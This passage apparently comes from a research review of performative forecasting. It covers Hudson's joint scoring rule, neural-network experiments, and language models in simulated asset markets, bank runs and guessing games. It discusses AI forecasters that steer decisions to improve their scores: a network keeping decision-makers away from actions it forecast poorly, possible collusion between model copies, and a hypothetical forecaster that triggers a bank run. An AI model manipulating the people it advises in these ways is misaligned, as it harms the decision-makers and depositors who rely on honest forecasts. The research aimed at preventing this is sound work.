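Hudson's remedy is to change the score for conditional forecasts that guide a decision. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it.

If the forecaster gives a single number, it scores best by reporting exactly 70 per cent, which is just too low to trigger the extra care, so most of these patients die. Its expected Brier loss is then 0.13, compared with more than 0.41 for any forecast that triggers the care.

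Asking for separate forecasts with and without the care does not solve this if doctors choose the option with the lower forecast risk. As in the epidemic example, the forecaster can exaggerate the risk of the option that is harder to predict. The doctors then reject that option and never test the false forecast.

Hudson's joint scoring rule uses two forecasters and pays each one the difference between their scores. Let q be the patient's actual chance of dying under the option that the doctors choose, and let p₁ and p₂ be the two forecasts for that option. The expected losses are

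L₁ = (p₁ − q)² + q(1 − q)

L₂ = (p₂ − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first forecaster's expected payment is therefore

L₂ − L₁ = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The uncertainty term, q(1 − q), is the same for both forecasters and cancels out, so neither gains by steering the doctors towards a more predictable outcome. Two honest forecasters each have an expected score of zero whatever the doctors do. With more than two forecasters, each receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores.

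The doctors also need to choose in a way that lets an honest forecaster expose a false report. Under one of Hudson's rules, they consider only the more favourable forecast for each option. Suppose one forecaster reports a 95 per cent risk with the extra care and its honest rival reports 20 per cent. The doctors use the 20 per cent forecast and give the care, and the honest rival gains 0.75², or 0.5625, from the other forecaster. If a forecaster instead falsely reports a 5 per cent risk without the care and its rival reports 90 per cent, the doctors withhold the care, and the false forecaster loses 0.85², or 0.7225, to its rival.

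Hudson proves that if both forecasters know the true chances, then in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks the option they would have picked if they had known those chances too. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition gives the guarantee, so Hudson thinks developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident. However, the forecast for the rejected option remains untested, so a forecaster could report 99 per cent instead of 90 for the case without the care and lose nothing.

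The same subtraction also works for a single published forecast. Suppose a second forecaster sees the published number p and makes its own forecast, which stays hidden until the outcome is known. Its best report is f(p), so the first forecaster's expected score after the subtraction is −(p − f(p))². For the charging plug, the fixed points at 20, about 47 and 95 per cent all score zero, while 100 per cent, the report that maximised the original score, now scores −0.0016. The first forecaster no longer gains by misstating the probability it expects or by choosing 95 over 20. But the score doesn't determine which fixed point it will publish, so the industry could still end up with either plug.

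### Preventing influence and removing it

Hudson tested the joint score on small neural networks in an artificial decision problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. A separate network with random weights set the true chance of each outcome. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences used the forecasts to choose actions, usually picking ones with better predicted results for itself.

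Hudson deliberately built in the incentive to influence the decision. Each training update took into account how a change in the forecast would affect the decision-maker's choice. The experiment can therefore show whether a joint score removes an existing incentive, but not whether ordinary training would create one.

With no remedy, the network became more accurate on the chosen actions than any of the networks trained with a joint score. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, at which point the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The problem was self-reinforcing because, when the network forecast an action poorly, training pushed it to keep the decision-maker away from that action and discouraged corrections that would make the action more attractive. A developer who could check only the forecasts for chosen actions would have judged this network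 the best.

Hudson implemented the joint score in two ways. In the exact version, the network competed with a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. The other version used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to produce two slightly different forecasts that competed with each other. In both versions, the forecasts stayed honest enough that the network's accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Both versions did better on these two measures than training with no remedy, and the differences were statistically significant.

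A second experiment started with a network that had already learned to influence decisions. Hudson compared both joint scores with a stop-gradient, like the one Treutlein and Hudson analysed, which removes the incentive directly by deleting the part of each update that runs through the decision. The exact joint score and the stop-gradient removed the influence at about the same speed. The dropout version was faster and led to more accurate forecasts and better results for the decision-maker.

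The exact version and the direct method perform alike because their updates are almost the same. Under a joint score, a forecaster gains from influencing the decision only if it outscores its rival by more on some actions than on others. It always ties with an identical copy, so it gains nothing from influencing the decision, and the part of the update that comes from this influence disappears as if Hudson had deleted it.

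The evidence for dropout is weaker. Its lead over the direct method was statistically significant, but its lead over the exact version was not, even though the direct method and the exact version behaved almost identically. Hudson has also given two different explanations for the lead, both as speculation. The first, in the 2024 version of the paper, is that dropout led to a wider range of actions during training. The second, in the 2025 version, is that small differences between the forecasts gave the more accurate forecaster a reason to get an action chosen, which helped training escape from bad forecasts.

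The main results changed little under other conditions, including averaging the forecasts, using the Brier score instead of the logarithmic score, adding more forecasters, and training the network on historical data first.

### Unequal knowledge, collusion and new situations

If the 2025 explanation is right, the feature that helped the dropout version is also a weakness. A forecaster with more information than its rival about some options can improve its score by steering the decision towards them. Suppose one forecaster in the intensive care example has learned the true risks, while the other has no information and always reports 50 per cent. A forecast of 50 per cent has a Brier loss of 0.25 whatever happens. Subtracting this constant from the informed forecaster's loss leaves its incentives the same as under the ordinary Brier score.

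Suppose the doctors average the two forecasts, which Hudson shows is safe when both forecasters know the truth. If the informed forecaster honestly reports 20 per cent with the extra care and 90 per cent without it, the averages are 35 and 70 per cent. The doctors therefore give the care, and the informed forecaster's expected loss is 0.16, so it earns 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If it instead reports 95 per cent with the care, the average with the care rises to 72.5 per cent. The doctors then withhold the care, and the forecaster's expected loss falls to 0.09, so it earns 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

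Two copies of the same model should have nearly equal knowledge. In Hudson's experiment, the disagreements that dropout produced did not lead to dishonest forecasts. But those disagreements were small and random, which is a much easier case than a lasting gap in a rival's knowledge, and Hudson leaves the general problem open.

Forecasters could also collude. If their only objective is payment, they cannot both profit from colluding, because their payments always add up to zero, but they also lose nothing by giving the same false report. If both report a 95 per cent risk with the extra care, the doctors withhold it and each forecaster still earns zero. Either could then gain 0.5625 by reporting honestly, so if training sometimes produces an honest report, it should end the collusion.

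The lie could last if both forecasters had acquired a goal other than maximizing their payments. It could also last if each reasoned that its copy would always give the same answer, because then neither would expect to gain by being the only honest one. Using copies therefore reduces the risk from unequal knowledge but may make collusion easier. Hudson's proof assumes that each forecaster treats the other's report as fixed. This assumption is natural for small networks trained by gradient descent, but it may not hold for a system that can reason about its copies.

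Even if the score works in training, the behaviour it produces may not carry over to new situations. Hudson doubts that training a model only on questions its forecasts cannot affect will give it the right incentives on questions they can affect. The direct method amounts to training on historical data, and it did reduce influence in the second experiment. But the network faced the same kind of decision in training and testing, unlike the share-price forecaster that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

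Hudson suggests including decision problems in training, with simple AI systems making the decisions, and using a joint score for the forecasts. A model might then learn to avoid influence only in problems that resemble the training problems. Hudson thinks this would be a somewhat unnatural way to generalise, but testing whether it happens would require training a model on one kind of decision and then testing it on another.

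## Simulated markets in which language models' forecasts set the price

Economists designed the learning-to-forecast market to study how people's expectations affect prices. Six participants forecast an asset's price over 50 periods. A computer calculates each price from their average forecast, and the participants earn money for accuracy.

Researchers have run these markets with language models in place of people. They use models that are already trained and do not train them further on the results, whereas Krueger and Hudson trained small learners.

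### How six forecasts become a price

The simplest version comes from an experiment with people that Heemeijer and three colleagues published in 2009. Under positive feedback, the computer sets

price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3) + noise,

and under negative feedback it sets

price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) + noise.

Shares are an example of positive feedback, because investors who expect a higher price buy more and push the price up. Crops are an example of negative feedback, because farmers who expect a higher price plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price. The noise is small, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

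Each rule has a single fixed point, which in these markets is a price instead of a probability. If all six participants forecast 60, both rules give a price of 20/21 × 63 = 60.

The six forecasters together have a weight of 20/21, or about 0.95, on the price, so each has a weight of about 0.16. Raising one forecast by 10 therefore raises the price by only 1.6, but if all six forecasters are identical copies of a model and each raises its forecast by 10, the price rises by 9.5.

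An exact forecast earns 1,300 points. The computer subtracts about 26.5 points for each unit of squared error, so a forecast off by 7 or more earns nothing.

Under positive feedback, a shared forecast far from 60 nearly comes true because the joint weight is so close to 1. The forecast misses by only a twenty-first of its distance from 60, so the pay gives participants little reason to correct it. If all six participants forecast 81, the price is 80 before noise, and each of them earns about 1,270 points. Under negative feedback, the same forecasts lead to a price of 40, and nobody earns anything.

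Neither rule rewards shading a forecast. The forecaster in the crowdfunding example gained by making the event more certain, but here the noise is the same size whatever anyone forecasts, so a participant can lower its expected error only by forecasting closer to the price.

A forecaster gains little by allowing for its own influence on the price. Suppose the other five participants forecast 80 under positive feedback. A forecaster that works out the price from their forecasts alone will report 79.05. One that also counts its own weight will report 78.87, which exactly matches the price before noise is added, but it earns only about 0.6 of a point more, out of 1,300.

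### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under two kinds of feedback

Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in both versions in March and April 2024. They kept the prompts close to the instructions for people, described the kind of feedback, and asked for some reasoning before each forecast. They gave the models every past price and the models' own past forecasts, and used a memory setting to control how many of their previous replies the models could also read.

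With a memory of three replies, GPT-4 behaved much as people had. Under negative feedback, its prices settled at 60 in 10 to 15 periods, compared with about 10 for people and about 25 for GPT-3.5. Under positive feedback, GPT-4's prices soon settled slightly above 60, where earnings are almost as high as at 60. GPT-3.5's prices swung widely and slowly, and in one market they rose for many periods before falling.

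Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also estimated how strongly each forecaster followed trends, measured as the share of the latest price change that it added to its next forecast. For people, this share averaged 0.67 under positive feedback and zero under negative feedback. Both models showed the same pattern, but GPT-3.5 followed trends more strongly than people did, and copies of the same model differed from one another less than people did.

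The models may have produced this pattern without understanding how their forecasts moved the price. Prices under negative feedback jump back and forth and then settle, so the models had no trend to follow. The prompts had also described the feedback. A better test would be to show a model the same price history under both descriptions and see whether its forecast changes.

The rule the models used under negative feedback is also unclear. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe them in one place as naive, meaning that they expect the last price to repeat, and in another as less naive than people. If forecasters only repeated the last price, the price would take much longer to settle. Starting from 81, it would go to 40, then 79, then 42, and would still be about 6 away from 60 after 25 periods.

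The models' written reasoning did not always match their forecasts. In the GPT-3.5 market where prices rose and then fell, the rise ended in period 39, when one forecaster lowered its forecast by 2.5 even though it had reasoned in writing that the price would rise further. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attributed the mismatch to the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is. An experimenter who compared the reasoning with the forecast might have suspected that the forecast was dishonest.

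The memory setting mattered more than temperature. When GPT-4 could read only its latest reply, its prices did not converge under either kind of feedback. Results from these markets therefore depend on the model's settings as well as the model itself.

### Many accurate paths, and bubbles that follow none of them

The larger study, *Machine Spirits*, put 15 models into a market that six groups of people had played in an experiment published in 2008. Forecasters have to look one period further ahead, and the rule, which has no noise, is

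today's price = (average forecast for tomorrow + 3) / 1.05.

The 3 is the asset's average dividend, and the 1.05 comes from an interest rate of 5 per cent. Each forecaster gets both figures in its instructions, and also learns there that a higher forecast will lead the pension fund it advises to buy more of the asset. The weights are the same as before, about 0.16 for each forecaster and 0.95 for all six combined.

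A forecast of tomorrow's price sets today's price, and it affects tomorrow's price only through how forecasters react to today's. These forecasts are therefore performative in a weaker sense than those in the earlier experiment.

A steady price of 60 is self-consistent in this market too, since (60 + 3) / 1.05 = 60. But forecasters can also be right while the price rises. If everyone forecasts 81 for tomorrow, today's price is 80. If everyone then forecasts 82.05 for the day after, tomorrow's price is 81, as forecast. The distance from 60 grows by 5 per cent each period, so after 50 periods the price has risen from 80 to about 289, and every forecast has been correct. Economists call this a rational bubble. Each starting price above 60 has its own such path, so many different forecasts would be accurate if everyone made them, as with the charging plug.

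Real forecasters tend to leave these paths because they extrapolate. Suppose yesterday's price, the latest they can see, was 100, up 5 per cent from the day before, and everyone expects it to keep rising at that rate. They forecast 110.25 for tomorrow, which makes today's price 107.9, a rise of 7.9 per cent. If they now extrapolate this faster rise, tomorrow's price is 122.4, which is 12 above their forecast, and nobody earns anything for that period. The price after that is about 153. The forecasts keep turning out too low because each new one pushes the price above the level previously forecast.

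A bubble of this kind is self-reinforcing, but its forecasts are not fixed points. The forecasters also lose most of their pay in it, so it is poor evidence that they were trying to raise their scores by steering the price.

Language models extrapolate even when their forecasts have no effect on the price. In *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that the models project recent trends in stock returns too far, although the returns of individual stocks tend to reverse. This extrapolation alone could start a bubble in a market where the forecasts set the price.

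### Fifteen models in the same market

*Machine Spirits* first tested markets made up of six copies of one model. It counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times its self-consistent level, for at least three periods in a row. The computer rejected forecasts above 1,000, which capped the price at about 955.

The last column of the table gives the share of forecasters whose forecasts failed a statistical test for being right on average.

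| Model | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price | Forecasters with detectable bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think (Ai2) | 17 | 17 | 954 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 20 | 20 | 919 | 75% |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 6 | 913 | 83% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 6 | 6 | 810 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 15 | 6 | 428 | 40% |
| GPT-4o Mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 0 | 95 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 20 | 0 | 78 | 98% |
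| OLMO-Instruct (Ai2) | 20 | 0 | 77 | 95% |
| R1-Qwen (DeepSeek) | 17 | 0 | 73 | 79% |
| R1-Llama (DeepSeek) | 19 | 0 | 67 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 6 | 0 | 66 | 81% |
| Gemma (Google) | 18 | 0 | 61 | 94% |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 0 | 61 | 25% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (Google) | 6 | 0 | 60 | 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (Google) | 6 | 0 | 60 | 0% |
| People | 6 | 5 | 790 | 69% |

Prices formed bubbles with five models and settled at or very near 60 with three. With the other seven they did neither, but wandered or stayed away from 60, and most of those models' forecasters were biased. Gemma's prices peaked close to 60 but averaged about 4 per cent below it.

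Qwen3-14B behaved most like people. It overpriced the asset by a similar amount, but its bubbles formed faster, in about seven periods compared with about 16 for people. They also deflated more slowly, taking about nine periods to lose half their height, while people's bubbles collapsed in about three. Qwen3-32B was the only model that formed bubbles only some of the time.

Only one of o3's six bubbles grew provably faster than a rational bubble would, but the other five may not have been accurate paths either. o3's bubbles took only about eight periods to form, which gives the statistical test few observations. A rational bubble that started at 100 would need about 60 periods to reach o3's average peak of 810. If o3's first prices were near the range of 0 to 100 that the instructions suggest, its prices must have risen much faster than any accurate path allows. o3's low rate of detectable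 bias is also weak evidence of accuracy, because bias is hard to detect in a price that moves wildly.

Some of these samples are small. At the 95 per cent confidence level, six bubbles in six runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 54 per cent, and no bubbles in six runs with a rate as high as 46 per cent. A model that formed bubbles 40 per cent of the time, as Qwen3-32B did, would produce none in six runs about one time in 21.

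This is less of a concern for Gemini-3-Flash, because every forecast was exactly 60, including in eight further runs with other memory and temperature settings. Qwen3-14B's result is also robust, since bubbles formed in 56 of 58 runs across nine combinations of settings.

### Size, training and reasoning

*Machine Spirits* attributes the differences to how capable a model is and how aggressively it extrapolates. By its account, a model forms bubbles if it is moderately capable and extrapolates aggressively. Weaker models cannot carry out the more elaborate extrapolation, and stronger ones work out that the price should be 60.

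To measure capability, the researchers averaged each model's scores on Humanity's Last Exam, AIME 25 and SciCode, which test expert knowledge, competition mathematics and scientific programming. To measure aggressiveness, they showed every model the same gently accelerating prices, from 53.65 to 67.47 over six periods, and asked for the price in period 8.

o3 fits this account badly. It formed a bubble in all six runs, yet the researchers elsewhere count it among the frontier or near-frontier models. GPT-4.1 is also on that list, and it neither formed bubbles nor settled at 60. If "middling" stretches far enough to include o3, the category explains little.

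Another problem is that the researchers looked for the pattern after seeing which of the 15 models formed bubbles, and a middle band is easy to find among so few models. Aggressiveness is also hardly an independent cause, because a model that extrapolates strongly from a sample of rising prices is already doing what creates a bubble. The explanation may still be right, but it needs to be tested on models other than these 15.

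Closely matched models give better evidence about what makes the difference.

| Models compared | Main difference | Runs with a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B with and without reasoning | Reasoning before the answer | 20 of 20, against 0 of 40 |
| OLMO-Think and OLMO-Instruct | Training, at the same size | 17 of 17, against 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B | Size | 20 of 20, against 6 of 15 |

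Qwen3-14B has a switch that turns off the long reasoning it writes before an answer. Nothing else about the model changes, so comparing the two settings is the study's cleanest test of the effect of reasoning. Reasoning caused the bubbles, but 90 per cent of the forecasters were still biased with it turned off.

The researchers then left reasoning off and prompted the model to think step by step and look for quadratic or exponential trends. Bubbles formed in 52 per cent of 40 runs. The prompt changed several things at once, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of curve-fitting. Reasoning also doesn't always lead to bubbles, since DeepSeek's two R1 models reason at length before answering and neither produced any.

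The two OLMO models both have 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so size cannot explain why one always formed bubbles and the other never did. The two Qwen3 models have 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the larger one formed fewer bubbles. If both had the same underlying rate of bubbles, all nine bubble-free runs would come from the larger model by chance about once in 14,000 times. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models from one family.

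Of the 15 models in the table, the three that settled at 60 are all smaller, cheaper versions in their makers' ranges, and their makers do not disclose parameter counts. The table therefore does not show that the largest models settle at 60. Companies have since released considerably stronger models, and the study did not include the full-sized GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, so it cannot show how the most capable systems would behave now.

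Further evidence on size comes from markets where models trade shares and their orders set the price. The models also forecast the price and earn a small bonus for accuracy, but their forecasts affect the price only if they trade on them. Bubbles in these markets can reflect a plan to resell at a profit, so they are less useful for studying whether forecasts are honest.

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran three such markets for each of six older models, with 20 copies of the model trading an asset worth 14. Prices generally stayed much closer to 14 than in markets with people. The mean squared distance from 14 was about 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 for GPT-3.5, compared with 430 for the average human price. When all six models traded together, a bubble formed in one of three markets.

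*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used a similar market with 14 models and found much larger bubbles with some of them. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, two Meta models with 70 billion parameters each, had mean squared distances of 113.8 and 0.05. On an asset worth 14, prices were typically off by about 11 with Llama 3.1 and about 0.2 with Llama 3.3. Since the models have the same number of parameters, the difference must come from other changes between the versions, probably in training.

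A model's tendency to form bubbles also depends on the market. Ouyang and Sui found that GPT-4o Mini produced some of the worst mispricing in their markets, with a mean squared distance of 106. In the learning-to-forecast market, the same model never formed a bubble, and its prices peaked at 95 on average. Bubbles also shrank when prompts discouraged biases such as trend-chasing, and grew when prompts encouraged them.

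The models' forecasts in those trading markets also extrapolated. When the price rose by one extra percentage point in the latest period, the models expected a return 0.12 points higher for the current period and 0.61 points higher over ten periods. They traded on these forecasts more consistently than human investors do. Ouyang and Sui suggest this is because a model writes its forecast just before its orders, so the forecast is part of the text that influences those orders.

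### Calculating 60 or remembering it

In *Machine Spirits*, a model could forecast a price of 60 without considering the other forecasters. The instructions give a dividend of 3 and an interest rate of 5 per cent, and finance textbooks value a permanent dividend by dividing it by the interest rate, which gives 3 / 0.05 = 60. The model might also have memorised the answer from its training data, because the original experiment was published in 2008.

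The researchers checked whether the models had memorized the original experiment. They searched the models' written justifications for words such as "Hommes", the lead author's name. They also showed each model the instructions and asked it to identify the experiment and give its main result and the height of its bubbles.

Five models (o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash) showed some sign of having been trained on the study. All five described its main finding, and all but Gemini-2.5-Flash identified the paper. None came close to the height of the bubbles, which peaked near 1,000. Their estimates were generally between 100 and 300. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes cited the price equation in its justifications, although its prompt did not contain it.

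The researchers conclude that memory does not drive their main results. This is reasonable for the bubbles, since most of the models that formed them showed no sign of recognising the study. It is less convincing for the forecasts of 60, because all three models that settled on 60 recognised at least the main finding. But o3 and GPT-4.1 also recognised the experiment and behaved quite differently, so recognition does not always lead to forecasts of 60.

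Changing the numbers would distinguish between the two explanations. With a dividend of 4 and an interest rate of 8 per cent, the self-consistent steady price is 50. A model that calculates the price should forecast 50, while one that repeats the memorized answer should still forecast 60.

A model that passed this test might not be choosing a fixed point. It could be applying the textbook formula while ignoring its own influence, looking for a forecast that would still be right after everyone's forecasts had set the price, or preferring a steady price because steady prices are easy to predict. All three lead to 60, just as a forecaster under Chan's drift model gave the same report whether it ignored its audience or allowed for it.

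### When different models share a market

A forecast of 60 is accurate only if the other forecasters also predict roughly 60. *Machine Spirits* tests what happens when they don't by filling a market with six different models: Qwen3-14B, OLMO-Think, R1-Llama, Gemma, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini. Only Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think form bubbles when trading among copies of themselves.

Bubbles formed in 26 of 50 runs. In 15 of the other 24, the price stayed calm throughout, usually at or near 60. In six runs, a bubble formed after the price had been fairly calm for the first 25 periods. Outcomes still varied when the researchers lowered the temperature, with bubbles in 11 of 20 runs at the lowest setting.

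Some of the bubbles were too large for the two bubble-forming models to have caused alone. If Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had both kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen above roughly 655, even if the other four models had forecast the limit of 1,000. It rose well above that, so Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini or both must have stopped forecasting 60.

To see how the two models changed, the researchers put each in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend, as they had to do to be accurate. If five forecasters predict 1,000 and the sixth stays at 60, the sixth forecast lowers the price from 955 to 806, but that forecaster is still wrong by more than 700 and earns nothing.

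The two models switched in different ways. GPT-5 Mini moved gradually, first blending its estimate of the asset's value with the trend. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to predict the other forecasters' forecasts and based its own on them. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 535.5 points per period over 15 runs, compared with 320.1 for GPT-5 Mini. Both averages are well below the maximum of 1,300.

| Sixth forecaster | Its average points per period | Average points of the five Qwen3-14B copies | Periods for the bubble to form | Periods to lose half its height |
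|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

With six copies of Qwen3-14B, bubbles took 6.6 periods to form and 8.6 to lose half their height. By comparison, Gemini-3-Flash made bubbles sharper, while GPT-5 Mini slowed them down. The researchers describe Gemini-3-Flash as exploiting the other forecasters in a way that made the market more volatile.

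That may make its behaviour sound more deliberate than the evidence can show. A forecaster that correctly expects trend-followers to push the price up will give a high forecast, which pushes the price up further, so the extra volatility could be a side effect of trying to be accurate. GPT-5 Mini's caution reduced volatility somewhat, but there is no sign that it gave up points on purpose to do so.

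The market does contain one small reward for steering the price. A participant's forecast for tomorrow sets today's price, which the computer compares with that participant's forecast from yesterday. The participant can therefore distort its new forecast to make yesterday's look more accurate.

Suppose Gemini-3-Flash forecast 100 for today's price, which is heading for 104, and can predict tomorrow's price exactly. If it lowers its forecast for tomorrow by 0.6, today's price falls by about 0.1. If the other forecasters don't react, it gains about 21 points today and loses about 10 tomorrow. This does count as shading, but a shift of 0.6 would be impossible to spot in a market where prices move by hundreds. A forecaster would also need the price equation to calculate the shift, and the researchers did not test for this kind of shading.

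The incentive changes if one model's forecast fills all six places, because the model could then make every forecast come true. After forecasting 81, it could forecast 82.05 for the following period, which would set the price at 81 and make the earlier forecast correct. It could continue along this rational bubble until the price reached the limit of 1,000. It could also forecast 60 every time. Both paths would earn full marks while they lasted, so the score would not determine which one the model chose.

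## Coordination games and betting markets played by language models

In a coordination game, beliefs affect the result only through what the players do, whereas in a learning-to-forecast market a computer turns forecasts directly into a price. Each player's best move in a coordination game depends on what it expects the others to do. Bank runs are the standard example. A bank invests most of its deposits for long periods, so it can repay a few depositors at any time but not all of them at once.

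### Why calm and panic both confirm themselves

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had language models play the depositors of such a bank. Fifteen depositors hold 15 units in total. The bank keeps 1.125 units in cash and the rest in long-term assets, which return 1.131 per unit at maturity but only 0.85 if the bank has to sell early. Once withdrawals pass 8.48 units, the remaining assets can't cover what the bank owes, and it fails.

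If everyone has one unit deposited, the ninth withdrawal brings the bank down. A depositor then faces these payoffs:

| | Bank survives | Bank fails after nine withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the deposit | 1.114 | about 0.82 |
| Withdraw in time | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A depositor should withdraw if they expect the bank to fail and leave the money in if they expect it to survive. Either expectation comes true if all fifteen depositors share it, because the bank survives when nobody withdraws and fails when everyone does.

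On these figures, keeping the deposit pays more on average as long as the chance of failure is below about 39 per cent. Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast, and depositors believe it and care only about their average payoff. Any forecast above 39 per cent makes them all withdraw, so the bank fails. Any lower forecast makes them all keep their deposits, so the bank survives. The only fixed points are 0 and 100 per cent, and both again score equally well, with a Brier loss of zero.

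In the basic version of the game, the depositors could not communicate. They saw the bank's cash, assets and remaining deposits, and the share withdrawn in the previous round. Each then reported a probability of withdrawing, which a program used to choose the action at random. Fu and colleagues ran five games with each of seven models, using copies of a single model in each game. The bank failed in 27 of the 35 games. It failed in all five games with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash, in four with Qwen3.8 Flash, in three with MiniMax-M3 and in none with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

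Five games are too few to rank the models. A model whose bank failed in all five might still save it up to 43 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's success in the bank game also did not carry over to a similar game in which lenders decide whether to renew a loan. The borrower defaulted in all five of its games. The models did better in a crowdfunding game, where backers get their money back if the project falls short. They launched 27 of 35 projects, probably because backers lose little when others don't contribute.

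Fu and colleagues had the models report how likely they were to withdraw, but did not ask how likely the bank was to fail. A depositor that reports a 60 per cent chance of withdrawing may expect the bank to fail, or may think failure unlikely but fear the loss. The results therefore can't show whether the depositors acted on accurate expectations.

Public information did calm depositors in another version of the game. They could join a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, and the members could vote to announce how much money they had locked in. The bank then failed in 9 of 35 games. The average withdrawal probability among depositors outside the coalition stayed near 20 per cent, but rose towards 53 per cent when there was no coalition. The coalition also made the bank safer directly, because withdrawals can't reach 8.48 units while members have locked in more than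 6.52. A published forecast doesn't lock in any money, so it can only work by changing what depositors expect.

### Fifty depositors per bank and a social network

Rajan and Ruaño (2026) added a social network in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, which simulated the panic of March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed and First Republic lost deposits before failing weeks later. GPT-4.1 mini played 50 depositors at each of SVB, First Republic and a safer regional bank.

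Rajan and Ruaño based the network on Twitter activity during the panic, so a few depositors had many connections and most had few. Some links were between banks, and far more of these connected SVB to First Republic than to the regional bank.

Each round, a depositor saw the bank's finances, a "probability of default", and the previous round's withdrawal rate and posts from its neighbours. It also knew whether insurance covered its deposit. It then either withdrew everything or left its money in the bank, and could write a post.

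Withdrawals could therefore spread through worried posts, the published withdrawal rate and the probability of default, which a formula raised after heavy withdrawals. If 20 per cent of depositors withdrew in a round, that probability rose by 2.2 percentage points. The simulation closed SVB once it had lost 25 per cent of its deposits, First Republic at 35 per cent and the regional bank at 40 per cent.

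The paper reports only one full run with language models in detail. In that run, SVB lost 30 per cent of its deposits and First Republic lost 40 per cent, so both failed. The regional bank lost 6 per cent and survived. The withdrawal rate was 81.3 per cent for uninsured depositors and 34.5 per cent for insured ones. The order of the failures is weak evidence about the depositors, because a script worsened SVB's condition and later gave First Republic extra cash.

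Rajan and Ruaño also ran 4,900 simulations that varied the links between banks, the number of connections within each bank, and how strongly bad news about SVB spilled over to other banks. The table shows how often First Republic failed in the 20 runs for each row.

| Active channels | First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| News spillover | 5% |
| Network within each bank | 5% |
| Links between banks | 20% |
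| Links and network | 65% |
| Links, network and spillover | 85% |

The jump from 20 to 65 per cent is probably too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 65 to 85 might be. The panic spread to First Republic through links between banks, then through the network within First Republic.

It is unclear whether language models played the depositors in these 4,900 runs, because the paper mostly describes the runs separately from its "full LLM" simulations. Depositors that followed a simple formula produced similar patterns, so the results probably come from the structure of the simulation. The prompt also described the models as more likely to withdraw if neighbours sounded worried or if many people had withdrawn in the last round. The study therefore reveals little about how GPT-4.1 mini would reason about other depositors without that guidance.

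### Adding a forecaster to the bank run

No agent in either study issues a public forecast. The displayed probability of default is the closest equivalent, because all depositors see it and their reactions affect whether the bank fails. But a formula produces it, and it was a poor guide to the outcome. In the run where both banks failed, it ended at 15.4 per cent for SVB and 22.3 per cent for First Republic.

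An experimenter could replace that number with a forecast from a separate language model. They would give the model the bank's condition, tell it that depositors will read its answer, and ask for the chance that the bank fails before the game ends. The experimenter should also delete the instructions about when to withdraw, or the response function will mostly reflect the prompt.

To measure the response function, the experimenter would restart the game many times from the same saved state, varying the forecast shown to depositors. Games with no forecast would give the unpublished probability. Estimating a failure rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 games, so testing forecasts from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, plus no forecast, would take 1,152 games. With 15 depositors and 12 rounds, that is up to about 207,000 decisions. The experimenter could then give the forecaster these results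 and compare its private, public and conditional forecasts, as in the test with the crowdfunding campaign.

This game could also test whether a forecaster would cause a panic to improve its score. Suppose a random shock makes one bank in five fail even when nobody withdraws. With the payoffs above, a forecast of 20 per cent keeps depositors from withdrawing and is accurate, but its expected Brier loss is 0.16. A forecast of 100 per cent starts a run and is also accurate, with a loss of zero. A forecaster that only minimised its expected loss would therefore always forecast 100 per cent, and every bank would fail.

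### Guessing what other players will guess

A forecaster in the bank run has to predict depositors who are themselves trying to predict one another. Guessing games test this skill. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. With two-thirds, the best guess is about 33 if the others average 50. If the others all reason this way and guess 33, the best guess is about 22, and repeating the reasoning leads towards zero.

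A public forecast of the average guess would change it. If a forecaster announced an average of 30 and every player believed it, they would all guess 20. In general, if players believe a forecast of m, the average will be two-thirds of m, so only a forecast of zero would come true.

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, asked five models to play 16 versions of the game that people had played in earlier experiments. Each model gave 50 separate answers per version. The prompt described the opponents, but the models did not play one another or learn any results. The table compares the models' average guesses in two versions with those of university students. The target is the fraction of the students' average that would have won.

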